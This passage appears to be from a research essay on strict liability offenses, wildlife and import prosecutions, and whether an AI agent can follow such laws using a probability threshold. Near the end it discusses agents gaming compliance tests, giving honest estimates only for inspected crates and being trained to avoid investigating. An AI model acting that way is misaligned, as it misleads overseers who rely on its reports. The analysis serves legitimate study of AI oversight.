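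Australia's defense of mistake of fact is narrow. The Attorney-General's Department's *9.2 Mistake of fact (strict liability)* distinguishes a mistake from ignorance, which is no excuse, however reasonable. The defendant must have considered whether the fact existed, either on this occasion or on an earlier one that he reasonably thought was similar. Taking care is not enough either. In *Geraldton v Munro*, a fisherman had a system for checking his crayfish, but some underweight tails got through. A court convicted him because he could not reasonably have believed that the system would catch them all. In Canada, he could have argued that the system was as good as anyone could reasonably expect.

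Australian absolute liability also removes the defense of mistake. Federal legislators mostly use it for elements of an offense that only mark the limits of federal power. The Attorney-General's Department's *6.2 Absolute liability* gives the example of threatening a public official. The offender must know that the victim is an official, but not that the official works for the federal government rather than a state. Absolute liability for that element does not convict an innocent person, because the threat is wrong whichever government employs the official.

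English courts, like American ones, start by presuming that an offense requires mens rea. Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, rented out rooms in a farmhouse, where her tenants smoked cannabis without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the conviction and held that courts should not treat an offense as absolute unless Parliament must have intended it to be.

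In *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1985), the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, turned this into a test for regulatory offenses. A statute overrides the presumption only if it does so clearly or by necessary implication, its subject is a matter of social concern such as public safety, and strict liability would encourage people to take more care. The builders had departed from approved plans, and Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* notes that there was no evidence that they realized the change was material. The judges decided that liability was strict only on whether the change was material.

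The Privy Council restated the test in *Nurse v Republic of Trinidad and Tobago* (2019), in which a company had declared a container of 51 gaming machines as office furniture. The local appeal court had inferred strict liability largely because the statute lacked the word "knowingly". The Privy Council told courts to ask more broadly what Parliament could have intended. The local court had also declined to adopt Canada's defense, partly because that defense makes the accused prove that he took care.

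### Testing the case for strict liability

Supporters of strict liability argue that guilty knowledge is too hard to prove in ordinary regulatory cases, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that proving wrongful intent is virtually impossible in most of them. That is a reason to excuse prosecutors from proving fault, but not to stop defendants from disproving it. Judges already hear evidence of care when they choose a sentence, so hearing it earlier takes little extra time. The drawback of the Canadian solution, which leaves defendants to prove they were careful, is that a defendant who can raise a reasonable doubt about whether he was careless, but cannot show that he was probably careful, will still be convicted.

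The incentive argument for strict liability is that people take more care when they know that no excuse will work. The Supreme Court of Canada found no evidence for this, and asked why a person who already took every reasonable precaution would take another. One possible answer is that a company that pays for every violation may invent a safeguard that no judge would have thought to demand, or give up a line of business that it can't run without violations. Someone with no influence over the violation can do neither. In *Lim Chin Aik v. Regina* (1963), the Privy Council considered the case of a man whom Singapore had barred from entering under an order that nobody had published or shown to him. It held that legislators are unlikely to intend strict liability for people whose conduct could not affect whether the law was obeyed.

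A third argument for strict liability is that people who choose a regulated trade accept its risks along with its profits. This is persuasive for a drug wholesaler, who can hire chemists and can leave the business if he dislikes the rules. It is weaker for a tourist who goes fishing once, and many regulations apply equally to professionals and occasional participants.

Supporters also say that the penalties are small and carry little stigma. This was often true when a typical fine was $20 or $25, but Ontario's pollution statute allowed a $5,000 fine for a first conviction and up to a year in prison for a later one. The appellant in *R. v. Croft* (Nova Scotia Court of Appeal, 2003) had been fined $5,000 for possessing undersized lobsters. Even a small fine comes with legal costs and the embarrassment of a conviction. Courts have also applied strict liability to offenses with heavier penalties,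 such as the five-year maximum in *Balint*.

The main objection to strict liability is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. A defense of reasonable care answers most of this objection and keeps most of the enforcement advantages, so the Canadian default is better supported than the stricter American version. The case for denying that defense is strongest when a firm runs a dangerous activity and could still develop better safeguards, and it is weaker for an offense like possessing an undersized fish.

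### When an agent performs the act

These arguments change when an AI agent does the work. An agent's logs make a violation easier to prove, but they don't show that any human knew what was in the documents it processed. If the law always required human knowledge, a company could protect itself by making sure no employee read those documents. This is a new reason to impose liability without proof of knowledge, but the law could still allow a defense of reasonable care, since the company or the developer holds the records that would support one.

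Incentives work only through people, because fines don't deter software. The Supreme Court of Canada contrasted a householder who pays for garbage collection with a large corporation that hires a small, inexperienced contractor to dump industrial waste. If the collector dumped the garbage in a river, the court reasoned, the householder probably did not cause or permit the pollution, but the corporation might well be responsible for its contractor's pollution because it could have controlled the work. The guitarist who uses an agent once is like the householder, and a firm that makes thousands of purchases through agents is like the corporation. The developer often has the most control over how carefully the agent checks the wood, but it doesn't import or possess the guitar, so an offense of importing or possession may not apply to it.

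The argument that people choose to enter a regulated trade is weaker when an AI agent acts for them. Someone who ships acid knows that he is handling acid, but a general-purpose agent can take its principal into a regulated activity without the principal noticing. The argument that penalties are small is also weaker, because agents repeat their mistakes. If an agent misjudged one shipment in a thousand, a firm that sent 100,000 shipments would commit about 100 violations, and prosecutors might charge each one separately.

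The form of the defense also matters more for agents than for people. Australia's defense depends on whether the person considered the facts, and a principal who left everything to the agent may not have done so. The principal may also know the agent's error rate, if the developer publishes it. A principal who knows that the agent misidentifies one wood sample in a hundred is in much the same position as the crayfish fisherman, who could not reasonably believe that his checks were perfect. In Canada, the same error rate might help the principal if no better check was reasonably available.

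## Prosecutions under wildlife, fisheries and import rules

Critics of overcriminalization often cite people who faced prison over lobsters, orchids or undersized fish. A law-following agent would have to find the same kinds of rules, so these cases help test whether it could. In five well-known cases, however, the government also accused the people involved of hiding something or of going ahead despite a warning, which popular retellings often omit.

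### The Lacey Act and due care

The Lacey Act makes it a federal offense to trade in wildlife or plants that someone took, transported or sold in breach of another law. Representative John Lacey introduced it in 1900 because poachers could evade a state's hunting laws by selling their game in neighboring states. Congress extended the Act to wildlife taken in breach of foreign law in 1935 and to foreign timber in 2008.

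A Lacey Act case involves two violations. Someone breaks an underlying law, such as a Honduran fishing regulation, and then the same person or someone else imports, sells or buys the product. A guitarist in Ohio could therefore be dealing in illegal wood because of what a logger did in Brazil.

The criminal penalty depends on what the trader knew about the first violation. Taft, Clement and colleagues explain in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, a government filing in the lobster case described below, that the Act punishes both people who knew the wildlife was illegal and people who should have known. An importer who knew commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison. One who should have known "in the exercise of due care" commits a misdemeanor, punishable by up to one year. This is a partial exception to the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse, because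 a careful trader with no reason to suspect a violation commits no crime under these provisions, although the government can still confiscate the goods.

Due care means the care that a reasonably prudent person would take in the same circumstances, so the standard is higher for people with more expertise. In 1981 a Senate committee gave the example of an Australian reptile. A zoo curator who knows that Australia restricts exports of the species must check for the permits, but an airline that carries the animal may not know enough to ask unless someone has warned it. If AI agents make foreign law easy to search, courts might begin to expect ordinary buyers to make such checks too.

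### Accidental killing of birds

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 protects more than 1,000 species, and its basic offense is a strict liability offense. A hunter who shoots a protected bird after honestly mistaking it for a starling, which the Act does not protect, can still be guilty. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a $15,000 fine for each bird.

Courts disagree about whether the Migratory Bird Treaty Act covers accidental deaths, such as those caused by oil pits, power lines and wind turbines. According to the National Law Review, two federal appeals courts have held that it does and two that it does not. The Tenth Circuit, one of the courts that applies the Act to accidents, limits it to harm that a company could foresee, as Public Domain's *The Trump Team's Incoherence On Migratory Bird Rules* explains.

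The executive branch has repeatedly changed its position on whether the Act covers accidental killing. In 2017 the Interior Department's lawyers concluded that it covers only intentional killing. A federal court in New York vacated that opinion in 2020, and the Biden administration withdrew it. The Department of the Interior's *Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37065* (2025) restored it, with an exception to account for the New York ruling. A week later the government dropped a plan for new rules on accidental deaths, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Allows Migratory Bird Killings, Cancels Further Protection* (2025) reported. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Incidental Take* (2026), a presentation from May, still gives this as the policy. But Public Domain reports that the Interior Department also announced a review of whether bird deaths at wind farms violate the Act,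 which is hard to reconcile with the department's opinion.

In September 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service took a similar approach to the Endangered Species Act. The Associated Press' *Killing endangered wildlife is legal if they aren't the target* (2026) quotes the agency's director, who gave the example that felling a tree does not illegally "take" the bats in it unless someone fells it to kill or capture them.

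An agent planning a wind farm could easily find the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, but it could not tell from the text alone whether killing birds accidentally is a crime. It would also have to know which appeals court covers the site and how the current administration interprets the law. It should consider that the next administration may interpret the law differently, because prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge. A company that had relied on the government's official opinion would have a good defense, but not a certain one.

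### McNab and the Honduran lobsters

David McNab owned a fishing fleet in Honduras and shipped frozen spiny lobster tails to Alabama. Two importers, Robert Blandford and Abner Schoenwetter, resold them, often through a fourth defendant, Diane Huang. Honduras required exporters to have lobsters inspected and processed there before shipping, and tails frozen together in bulk plastic bags had skipped that step. Popular accounts describe the crime as packing lobsters in plastic bags instead of boxes. Other Honduran rules set a minimum tail length of 5.5 inches, protected egg-bearing lobsters, and required boats to unload in a Honduran port and report their catch.

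The Department of Justice's *Four Involved in Lobster Harvesting & Distribution Found Guilty* (2000) describes a concealed trade. Documents at the trial indicated that McNab reported and processed about half of his harvest and exported the other half without the Honduran government's knowledge. Someone had clipped the egg-bearing parts off some of the tails. Most shipments landed in Alabama, which had no lobster rules of its own. Taft and colleagues put the shipments at about 400,000 pounds, worth $4.6 million.

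Critics say the seafood was imported openly. Kamenar (2013) told a House committee that the catch passed inspection on the Honduran island of Roatán, traveled in transparent bags and passed inspection again in the United States. *Abner Schoenwetter* (2010), from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), presents Schoenwetter as a hard-working small businessman imprisoned for a seafood sale.

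The jury convicted all four of conspiracy, and the three men of knowingly importing goods contrary to law. Only Blandford and Huang were convicted under the Lacey Act. Blandford was convicted both on counts that required him to have known of the violation and on counts that required only that he should have known. Huang was convicted on counts of the second kind and of false labeling. The men each received 97 months in prison and Huang received 24.

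The defendants' best argument was that the Honduran size limit was invalid. After the trial, McNab persuaded a Honduran court to annul the limit because officials had issued it improperly, and the Honduran embassy then supported his appeal. In *United States v. McNab*, Wilson (2003) wrote for a divided appeals court that the annulment applied only to the future, so the limit had been valid when the lobsters arrived. Judge Fay dissented. He thought American judges should accept the Honduran ruling, and that the convictions had to be overturned because the jury might have relied on the void limit.

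An agent working for the importers could have found the rules. Honduras published the processing rule in its official gazette in 1993 and the size limit in January 1996. The agent would have had to search the gazette and translate the Spanish, or ask the Honduran fishing agency. When a US fisheries officer wrote to that agency on February 9, 1999, its director described the rules in a letter three days later. The agent could not have foreseen the annulment, but it could safely have treated a published limit as binding. It would still have needed someone to measure the tails and look for signs of clipping.

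### Gibson and the fingerboards

Federal agents raided Gibson Guitar in Tennessee in 2009 and again in 2011. Months after the second raid, The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, complained that the government was holding more than $1 million of the company's property and had filed no charges. Gibson had a reasonable defense in the second raid, which concerned ebony and rosewood from India. India banned exports of thick sawn wood but allowed exports of instrument parts, and a fingerboard blank could arguably count as either.

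The first raid concerned ebony from Madagascar, which had banned exports of unfinished ebony in 2006. A Gibson employee visited the country in 2008 on an organized trip, and the organizers handed out a translation of the ban and explained that it covered fingerboard blanks. The employee told colleagues, but the company kept receiving the wood through a supplier. Gibson accepted these facts in a settlement with the Justice Department in August 2012. It paid a $300,000 penalty and $50,000 for conservation, and gave up its claim to the Madagascan ebony. The government agreed not to prosecute and acknowledged that the Indian rule was unclear. Gibson's chief executive said the company had settled because a trial would have cost millions.

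Because the case never reached trial, no court decided whether Gibson had known that the wood was illegal or had failed to take due care. For the ebony from Madagascar, an agent with access to the company's files could have learned of the ban without searching foreign law, because a colleague had already reported it. For the Indian wood, the agent would have had to compare the thickness of each blank with Indian export categories, and it would still have been uncertain whether the export was legal. It could have asked the Indian authorities for a ruling or bought fingerboards that were clearly finished.

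### Norris and the orchids

George Norris, a Texas orchid dealer in his sixties, imported plants from a Peruvian grower, Manuel Arias Silva. CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, required a Peruvian export permit for every orchid in the case. Tropical lady's slippers also needed an American import permit. Norris pleaded guilty to conspiracy, smuggling and making false statements, all of which require knowledge or intent. He received 17 months in prison.

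His wife, Kathy Norris (2009), told a House subcommittee in *The Overcriminalization of Conduct* that this was "a paperwork violation". She said that almost all the plants came from Arias's greenhouses, and that the two men could probably have obtained the right permits with more time and money. She also said that every orchid importer did the same, and that her husband pleaded guilty because they could not afford to fight. He was ill in prison and spent 71 days in solitary confinement. The Heritage Foundation's *The Unlikely Orchid Smuggler* presents him as a respected specialist who supplied universities and the Bronx Zoo.

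The court record describes deliberate concealment as well as missing paperwork. *United States v. Norris* (Strom, 2006) upheld the sentence and described letters in which Norris and Arias discussed how to avoid detection. They put undocumented orchids at the bottom of shipments, with legal ones on top to satisfy inspectors. Arias labeled the plants as species his permits covered and sent Norris a key to their real names. According to the Department of Justice's *Texas Orchid Grower Sentenced for Smuggling Protected Peruvian Orchids* (2004), about 490 of the 1,145 plants in one shipment were species the permit did not cover.

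Both accounts could be largely true. Greenhouse-grown plants do less harm to wild populations than collected ones, but that doesn't explain the false labels. The permit rule was also easy to discover. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Eaton* (1999), an importer of boa constrictors learned of it by asking at the Fish and Wildlife office in Miami's airport. An agent that handled Norris's mail would have seen the key to the labels. A customer's agent would have had the much harder task of identifying the plants themselves, perhaps from photographs taken when they were not in flower.

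### Yates and the undersized grouper

In 2007 an officer boarded John Yates's fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico and measured red grouper against the 20-inch legal minimum. WGBH (2015) reported that he found 72 undersized fish in a catch that Yates put at more than 3,000. Yates received a civil citation. Cause of Action, an advocacy group that supported him in court, said the fish were short by an inch or less and that such conduct normally leads to a civil fine or a permit sanction.

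Yates was prosecuted for getting rid of the undersized fish. The officer had put them in crates and told him to leave them alone until the boat reached port, according to the appeals opinion in vLex's *United States v. Yates*. Yates had his crew throw them overboard and replace them with other fish, and a crew member later disclosed the switch. Prosecutors charged him under a statute, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, that sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for destroying a "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. A second charge accused him of destroying property to prevent its seizure. Both offenses require deliberate conduct. The jury convicted him of both, and he received 30 days in prison and three years of supervised release, according to Bracewell's *What A Fishy Case Tells Us*.

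In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a fish is not a "tangible object" under the Enron-era statute, which covers objects used to record or preserve information. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the term plainly includes fish, but criticized the law as too broad and too harsh. NACDL (2015) quoted her remark that the case raised "the real issue: overcriminalization". The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. John L. Yates* (2015) left Yates's other conviction in place.

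An agent could easily have looked up the size limit, but applying it required measuring each grouper correctly. The officer measured them with their mouths closed and their tails pinched. No one could have predicted whether the Enron-era statute covered fish, since the justices split almost evenly. But the agent could have refused to help without settling that question, because the officer had given Yates a direct order.

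### Sunseri and the closed trail

In September 2024 Michelino Sunseri ran up and down the Grand Teton in Wyoming in under three hours, apparently a record. On the way down he took an old trail that cut off a switchback, which saved him from weaving between hikers. According to Buckrail, a National Park Service regulation forbids "leaving a trail or walkway to shortcut between portions of the same trail". The maximum penalty is six months in jail and a $5,000 fine. The regulation doesn't specify a state of mind, but that made little difference in this case because Sunseri was open about the detour.

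Rangers said signs clearly marked the trail as closed. According to East Idaho News' *Trump pardons Grand Teton speed-runner's shortcutting offense*, small signs near the top and bottom read "closed for regrowth" and "short cutting causes erosion". Sunseri's lawyers called the signs inadequate. Past practice gave them some support, since GearJunkie reports that Kilian Jornet used the same shortcut in a 2012 record run and faced no charge. But Deseret News (2025) reports that Sunseri had climbed the mountain 44 times in preparation, so he had many chances to notice the signs.

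Sunseri rejected a plea deal that included a fine and a five-year ban from the park. The Park Service tried to withdraw from the case in May 2025, citing "overcriminalization", but the Justice Department continued the prosecution and a magistrate judge found him guilty that September. Prosecutors later agreed to seek dismissal if he did 60 hours of community service. President Trump pardoned him on November 7, 2025, before sentencing, according to Wyoming Public Media (2025). Sunseri's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation still object to rules that let "low-level park officials" turn harmless conduct into crimes, Cowboy State Daily (2025) reported.

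An agent planning the run could have found the regulation online, but it would also have had to check the park's own restrictions and compare the route with a map of open trails. The main danger would have been relying on GPS tracks from earlier record runs, which would have made the shortcut look like a normal part of a fast route. The agent would have learned otherwise only from the signs or the park's staff.

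### How typical these cases are

No good count of wildlife and import prosecutions exists to compare with these five cases. The low totals from Klein and Grobey and from TRAC cover regulatory offenses of every kind, and they do not show how many violations went unpunished. The Department of Justice (2004) announced another company's guilty plea over about 30,720 undersized Honduran lobsters, so McNab's case was not unique. Sunseri's case was more unusual, since East Idaho News reports that he was the first record-seeker to face formal consequences for a shortcut that others had taken.

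Most of these cases became famous through campaigners and defense lawyers, who had good reason to choose sympathetic defendants. If many importers had gone to prison for honest mistakes, they would probably have publicized those cases instead of one about a dealer who had a code for false labels. This gives some support to Klein and Grobey's view that such imprisonment is rare. But smaller penalties, such as the loss of a $400 guitar at customs, could easily go unnoticed because the people who suffer them are unlikely to testify before Congress.

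The selection of cases also makes an agent's task look easier than it usually is. Norris's agent could have kept him out of prison by refusing to help with the labels, and Yates's agent could have done the same by telling him to obey the officer. The guitarist buying from Lisbon is more like one of Norris's customers, who had no key showing which species the plants really were.

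## Why a test based on the agent's beliefs fails for strict liability offenses

An agent that cannot examine the guitar in Lisbon must decide whether to buy it based on a probability. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a law-following AI as an agent that refrains from actions it believes would violate a law it must follow, though they might let it take some legal risk. O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* gives a version of this rule in pseudocode. The agent refuses to do anything clearly illegal. If an act may be illegal, the agent gives a legal adviser all the relevant information, asks what legal consequences to expect, and weighs them against the benefit to its principal. It goes ahead with everything else. The weighing step is close to how an AI henchman reasons.

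A belief-based legality threshold replaces the weighing with a fixed limit. The agent refuses an act when

P(the act is illegal | the agent's evidence) ≥ t

Here P is the probability the agent assigns after considering its evidence, and t is a limit the developer or a regulator chooses, for example 5 percent.

### Doubt about the rule and doubt about the facts

The probability combines doubt about what the rule forbids with doubt about what the facts are. Suppose an import is illegal only if a rule covers a certain species and the wood belongs to that species. If the two doubts are independent,

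P(illegal) = P(the rule covers the species) × P(the wood is that species)

An agent that is 80 percent sure of the rule, and sees a 5 percent chance that the wood is the species it covers, estimates a 4 percent chance that buying the guitar is illegal. If the agent refuses only at 5 percent or above, it buys the guitar.

The single figure does not show whether the agent is unsure about the facts, as with Brazilian rosewood, or about the rule, as with Gibson's Indian fingerboards. That difference can decide a case if the offense requires knowledge, but not under American-style strict liability.

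*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) measured both kinds of doubt in experiments with planning agents under encoded rules. For one agent, the system reported 129 breaches of a rule about a cube in a forbidden cell, but 68 of these were false alarms because the system had misjudged the cube's position, even though the setting was very simple. For another rule, the choice of how to measure compliance changed an agent's score by up to 32.3 percent. For strict liability, missed breaches matter more than false alarms because they let a real offense through.

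An agent could estimate doubt about a rule by checking how much competent readers disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a set of "reasonable interpreters" who must rely on the text, have a legal or practical basis for their reading, and reason consistently. It measures their disagreement by entropy, which is zero when they all agree and highest when they split evenly. The agent would need to base its threshold on the share of interpreters who find an act illegal, because entropy is the same whether nine in ten find the act legal or nine in ten find it illegal.

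O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore ways of escaping conviction that don't make the act lawful, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. President Trump's pardon of Sunseri would therefore not count as evidence that the shortcut was legal. Court decisions are hard to predict for rules that are rarely litigated, which probably include many minor regulations because people pay the fine instead of appealing. A court may also have evidence that the agent lacked, such as a laboratory report on the wood.

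The agent's estimate of the facts may be worse than its estimate of the law. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which concerns AI systems that decide benefit claims, argues that current systems fail to recognize when they have too little information, and that most benchmarks don't test for this. A system with that weakness might put the chance of Brazilian rosewood at 1 percent because the listing mentions nothing suspicious, even though it gives no evidence either way.

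### Ten thousand purchases

Accurate estimates would not solve the problem. Suppose a state makes it a strict liability offense to possess an undersized lobster, and a seafood dealer's agent buys 10,000 crates a year, relying on the sellers' records. The agent correctly estimates that each crate has a 0.1 percent chance of containing an undersized lobster. A test with a 5 percent threshold would allow every purchase.

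The expected number of illegal crates is 10,000 × 0.001, or 10. If the crates are independent, the probability of at least one illegal crate is 1 − 0.999^10,000, which is more than 99.99 percent. That probability exceeds 5 percent by the 52nd crate. By the end of the year the dealer has probably committed about ten offenses and cannot use the agent's honest belief as a defense, even though the agent never bought a crate it believed to be illegal.

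A lower threshold doesn't help, because the agent cannot tell the ten bad crates from the rest. Setting t at 0.1 percent or less would stop them, but the agent would then refuse all 10,000 crates, about 9,990 of which were legal. To keep the chance of any breach during the year below 5 percent, the dealer would have to reduce the risk per crate to about one in 195,000, which only better measuring could achieve.

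The errors may also cluster. If every crate came from one boat with a faulty gauge, the dealer might have several clean years and then hundreds of violations in one season. The long-run average could still be ten a year, but a prosecutor would be much more likely to notice.

Moral philosophers have found the same difficulty in absolute prohibitions. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A sniper may shoot a deliberate killer but never an innocent person. Since he is unsure whether the skiers are innocent, he may shoot only if the chance of shooting an innocent person is below some threshold. That chance is just below the threshold for each skier, so he may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above it, so it seems he may not shoot both.

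Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, replies that such prohibitions apply to each choice separately, so there is no further question about the pair. He admits the odd result that the sniper may kill both skiers with a single bullet if he could also have shot them one at a time, but not if the single bullet was his only option. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend a similar position on the ground that moral constraints protect individual people, not groups. That defense is less convincing for fishing rules than for killing. A minimum size for lobsters protects the stock, and the dealer violates no individual's rights, so the total number of undersized lobsters is what matters.

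Tarsney also tries to explain where a threshold could come from, since it seems arbitrary to permit an act at a 27 percent risk of wrongdoing and forbid it at 28. His example is a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a game. Tarsney ranks the possible outcomes from a broken promise at the bottom to a kept one at the top. Only if the chance that the man promised is 50 percent or more is helping at least as likely as watching the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. The argument gives a principled minimum of caution, but Tarsney accepts that 50 percent is implausibly lenient for serious wrongs such as punishing an innocent person, and a developer could not use the argument to choose 5 percent over 2 or 10.

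### When research creates guilt

Offenses that require knowledge cause the opposite problem, because an agent that investigates can expose its principal to criminal liability. If the agent buys the guitar without checking and nobody learns that the wood is Brazilian rosewood, the guitarist commits no crime under the Endangered Species Act, which makes only knowing violations criminal. If the agent finds an old repair invoice that names the species and the purchase goes ahead anyway, a prosecutor can argue that the guitarist knew.

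A principal might even be treated as knowing information that only its AI agent has read. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 1952 New Jersey decision under which a corporation has notice of the contents of its own records. If courts applied that rule to an AI agent's files, a company could be held to know the contents of every document its agents had ever opened.

An agent that refuses the purchase after finding the invoice avoids most of the danger. But the guitarist may already own the guitar when the agent finds the invoice, and if he then ships it abroad to a buyer, he does so knowingly. The search may also turn up weaker evidence, such as a remark by the dealer that the wood "looks old". That might raise the probability without reaching the threshold, and it would leave a record that the agent noticed a risk and went ahead, which could be damaging where recklessness is enough for guilt.

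The belief-based threshold also gives the agent no reason to investigate. If P is the chance of committing a crime that requires knowledge, P stays near zero while the agent is ignorant, however likely the wood is to be Brazilian. Checking could not lower P much and might raise it, so a developer who trained an agent to pass the test with little effort could end up training it not to check.

Ignorance can also leave nobody responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which examines who is liable for crimes that an AI agent organizes, finds that in 10 of 20 outcomes a person would be liable if he had the required knowledge, intent or negligence. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An agent that sees only a 4 percent chance that the fact is true is far below that standard.

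### Judging conduct alone

One fix is to ignore the agent's state of mind and judge only what it does. O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a misdemeanor that prohibits making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. An agent complies with this law if it never makes such a statement, whether or not software can know that a statement is false. They suggest calling the AI version "deceptive business practice*", where the asterisk distinguishes it from the human offense. In the guitar example, the agent would estimate the chance that the import lacks a required certificate. Ignorance would no longer lower that estimate, so the agent would have a reason to check.

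The main objection to ignoring state of mind is that some acts are crimes only because of the intent behind them. In many American states, for example, it is a crime to possess a crowbar with intent to commit burglary. If the test ignored intent, every purchase of a crowbar would count as the offense, and the agent would have to refuse them all.

O'Keefe and colleagues also offer a milder version, in which the agent commits the offense only if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harmful consequence. This version would allow the crowbar in most cases. But it works poorly for regulatory offenses, because many of them have no harmful consequence to expect.

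Comparing agents with people may also become harder. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that agents may soon copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories. A jury would struggle to decide what a person who did those things would have known. He therefore prefers to give agents their own legal duties, so that courts can develop mental-state rules that suit agents.

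Judging only the agent's conduct changes how an inspector scores the ten bad crates, but it doesn't help the agent find them. The agent still has only its estimate of 0.1 percent when it decides whether to buy.

### Inferring what the agent knew

Courts could instead infer a mental state for the agent. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. But courts cannot observe human minds either, so they infer what people knew from their actions and the information available to them.

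O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI system could count as knowing whatever someone entered into it during the task, and perhaps whatever appeared often in its training data. Its instructions and its reasoning trace (the text that many models produce while working through a problem) would be evidence of what it intended. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes inferring intent from the goals that a system pursues. The proposal is based on the practice of establishing a company's intent from the combined conduct and knowledge of its employees, even if no single employee is culpable.

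These proposals assume that a mental state can be whatever best explains behavior. In a poll described in O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report, participants were evenly split between applying that view to humans and having a court look for what the person actually experienced. Most accepted some form of the explanatory view for AI systems.

A reasoning trace with no guilty thought in it is weak evidence of innocence, because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, it is unclear how accurately traces reflect the process that produced an answer. The rule about inputs has a more serious defect. It would treat the agent as knowing everything in every document it opened, including a line on page 300 that had no effect on its decision. This would give developers more reason to let their agents read less.

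Even a perfect method for determining an agent's beliefs would be irrelevant in the lobster case, since the offense doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Kingston makes this point about a self-driving car in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), following the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. Speeding is a strict liability offense, so a court could find that the car's software had committed it without deciding whether software has a mind.

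### Requiring reasonable care

A regulator could require the agent to investigate properly before it relies on an estimate. An agent that relied on its 4 percent estimate and bought the guitar without asking the dealer about the wood would then fail the test, even if the wood turned out to be legal. The Lacey Act's due care standard works in a similar way for people who trade in illegal wood. The agent would no longer gain by staying ignorant, and its records could support a due diligence defense in countries that allow one. How much the agent must check could depend on the stakes. One question to the dealer might be enough for a single guitar, while buying 10,000 crates of lobsters would justify paying someone to measure them.

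Someone would have to decide how much checking is reasonable. The workshop report describes a study of how people and language models judge negligence. Human jurors gave much more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and the models did the same. If most purchasing agents skipped a check, jurors and models might both come to see skipping it as reasonable. Regulators could avoid this by specifying the checks for common transactions, but that would mean writing even more rules.

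The best objection to requiring reasonable care is that such care is no defense to the stricter American offenses. The requirement would reduce violations, but the agent could not truthfully promise its principal that there would be none.

### Counting breaches over many acts

A developer could limit the total risk by having the agent add up the probabilities of breach for all its acts in a year and stop when the sum reached a set budget. With a budget of one expected breach, the dealer's agent could buy 1,000 crates at a risk of 0.1 percent each. If it paid someone to measure the lobsters and this cut the risk to 0.01 percent, it could buy all 10,000. The budget therefore gives the agent a reason to pay for better checks, while a 5 percent threshold gives it none because every crate passes without them.

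The workshop report mentions a proposal that compares rates instead. Under it, an AI system would be acting unreasonably if it caused injury more often than all actors, human and AI together, who engage in the same type of conduct. If the same approach applied to illegal crates, and dealers as a whole bought 30 of them in every 10,000 crates, an agent that bought ten in every 10,000 would pass.

With a budget, the agent must refuse the 1,001st crate even though it is no riskier than the first. The dealer could also get around the limit by splitting its purchases among ten agents, each with its own budget. One budget per dealer would prevent this, but a large dealer would then reach the limit sooner than an equally careful small one. A rate treats large and small dealers alike, but it lets a large dealer commit any number of violations as long as it buys enough legal crates.

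A better record than other dealers is not a defense to strict liability, although it might persuade a prosecutor not to bring the case or a judge to reduce the fine. Violations can also be counted only if someone detects them. Injured people usually complain, but an undersized lobster may reach a restaurant unnoticed.

### Keeping the test as a measure of disposition

The belief-based threshold can still show whether an agent is trying to obey the law. Suppose two agents each buy an illegal crate. One had estimated a 0.1 percent chance that the crate was illegal. The other had estimated a 60 percent chance and bought it anyway because inspections are rare. The violations are identical, but the first agent needs better data, while the second agent's developer should retrain or withdraw it. Used this way, the test separates a law-following AI from a henchman without implying that an agent that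 passes never breaks the law. Kolt and colleagues treat the level of assurance as a design choice between probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees. Only probabilistic specifications are realistic for an agent that relies on sellers' records.

A developer could check whether the agent's estimates are honest by comparing them with inspection results. Among 10,000 crates that the agent rated at 0.1 percent, inspectors should find about ten that are illegal. If they found 30 and the errors were independent, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The agent might be wrong about its suppliers, or its training might have rewarded low estimates because they let it finish the job. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the same concern about legal reasoning, where an agent may rationalize instead of trying in good faith to interpret the law.

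*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that a disposition can be measured at all. An agent that merely behaves lawfully is hard to distinguish from one that treats the law as binding, and AI agents have repeatedly found ways to score well on a test without doing what it was meant to measure. An agent could learn to give accurate estimates for the crates that inspectors open and low ones for the rest. Random inspections would make this harder, as long as the agent could not predict them and the inspectors measured the lobsters themselves instead of relying on the same records as the agent.

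## Sanctions and export controls

Economic sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, companies and countries, and export controls restrict where goods, software and technical information may go. An AI agent can break either kind of rule just by paying an invoice or answering a question. In the United States, civil liability is generally strict for both, and a single small payment can carry a penalty of several hundred thousand dollars.

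### Blocked people and the companies they own

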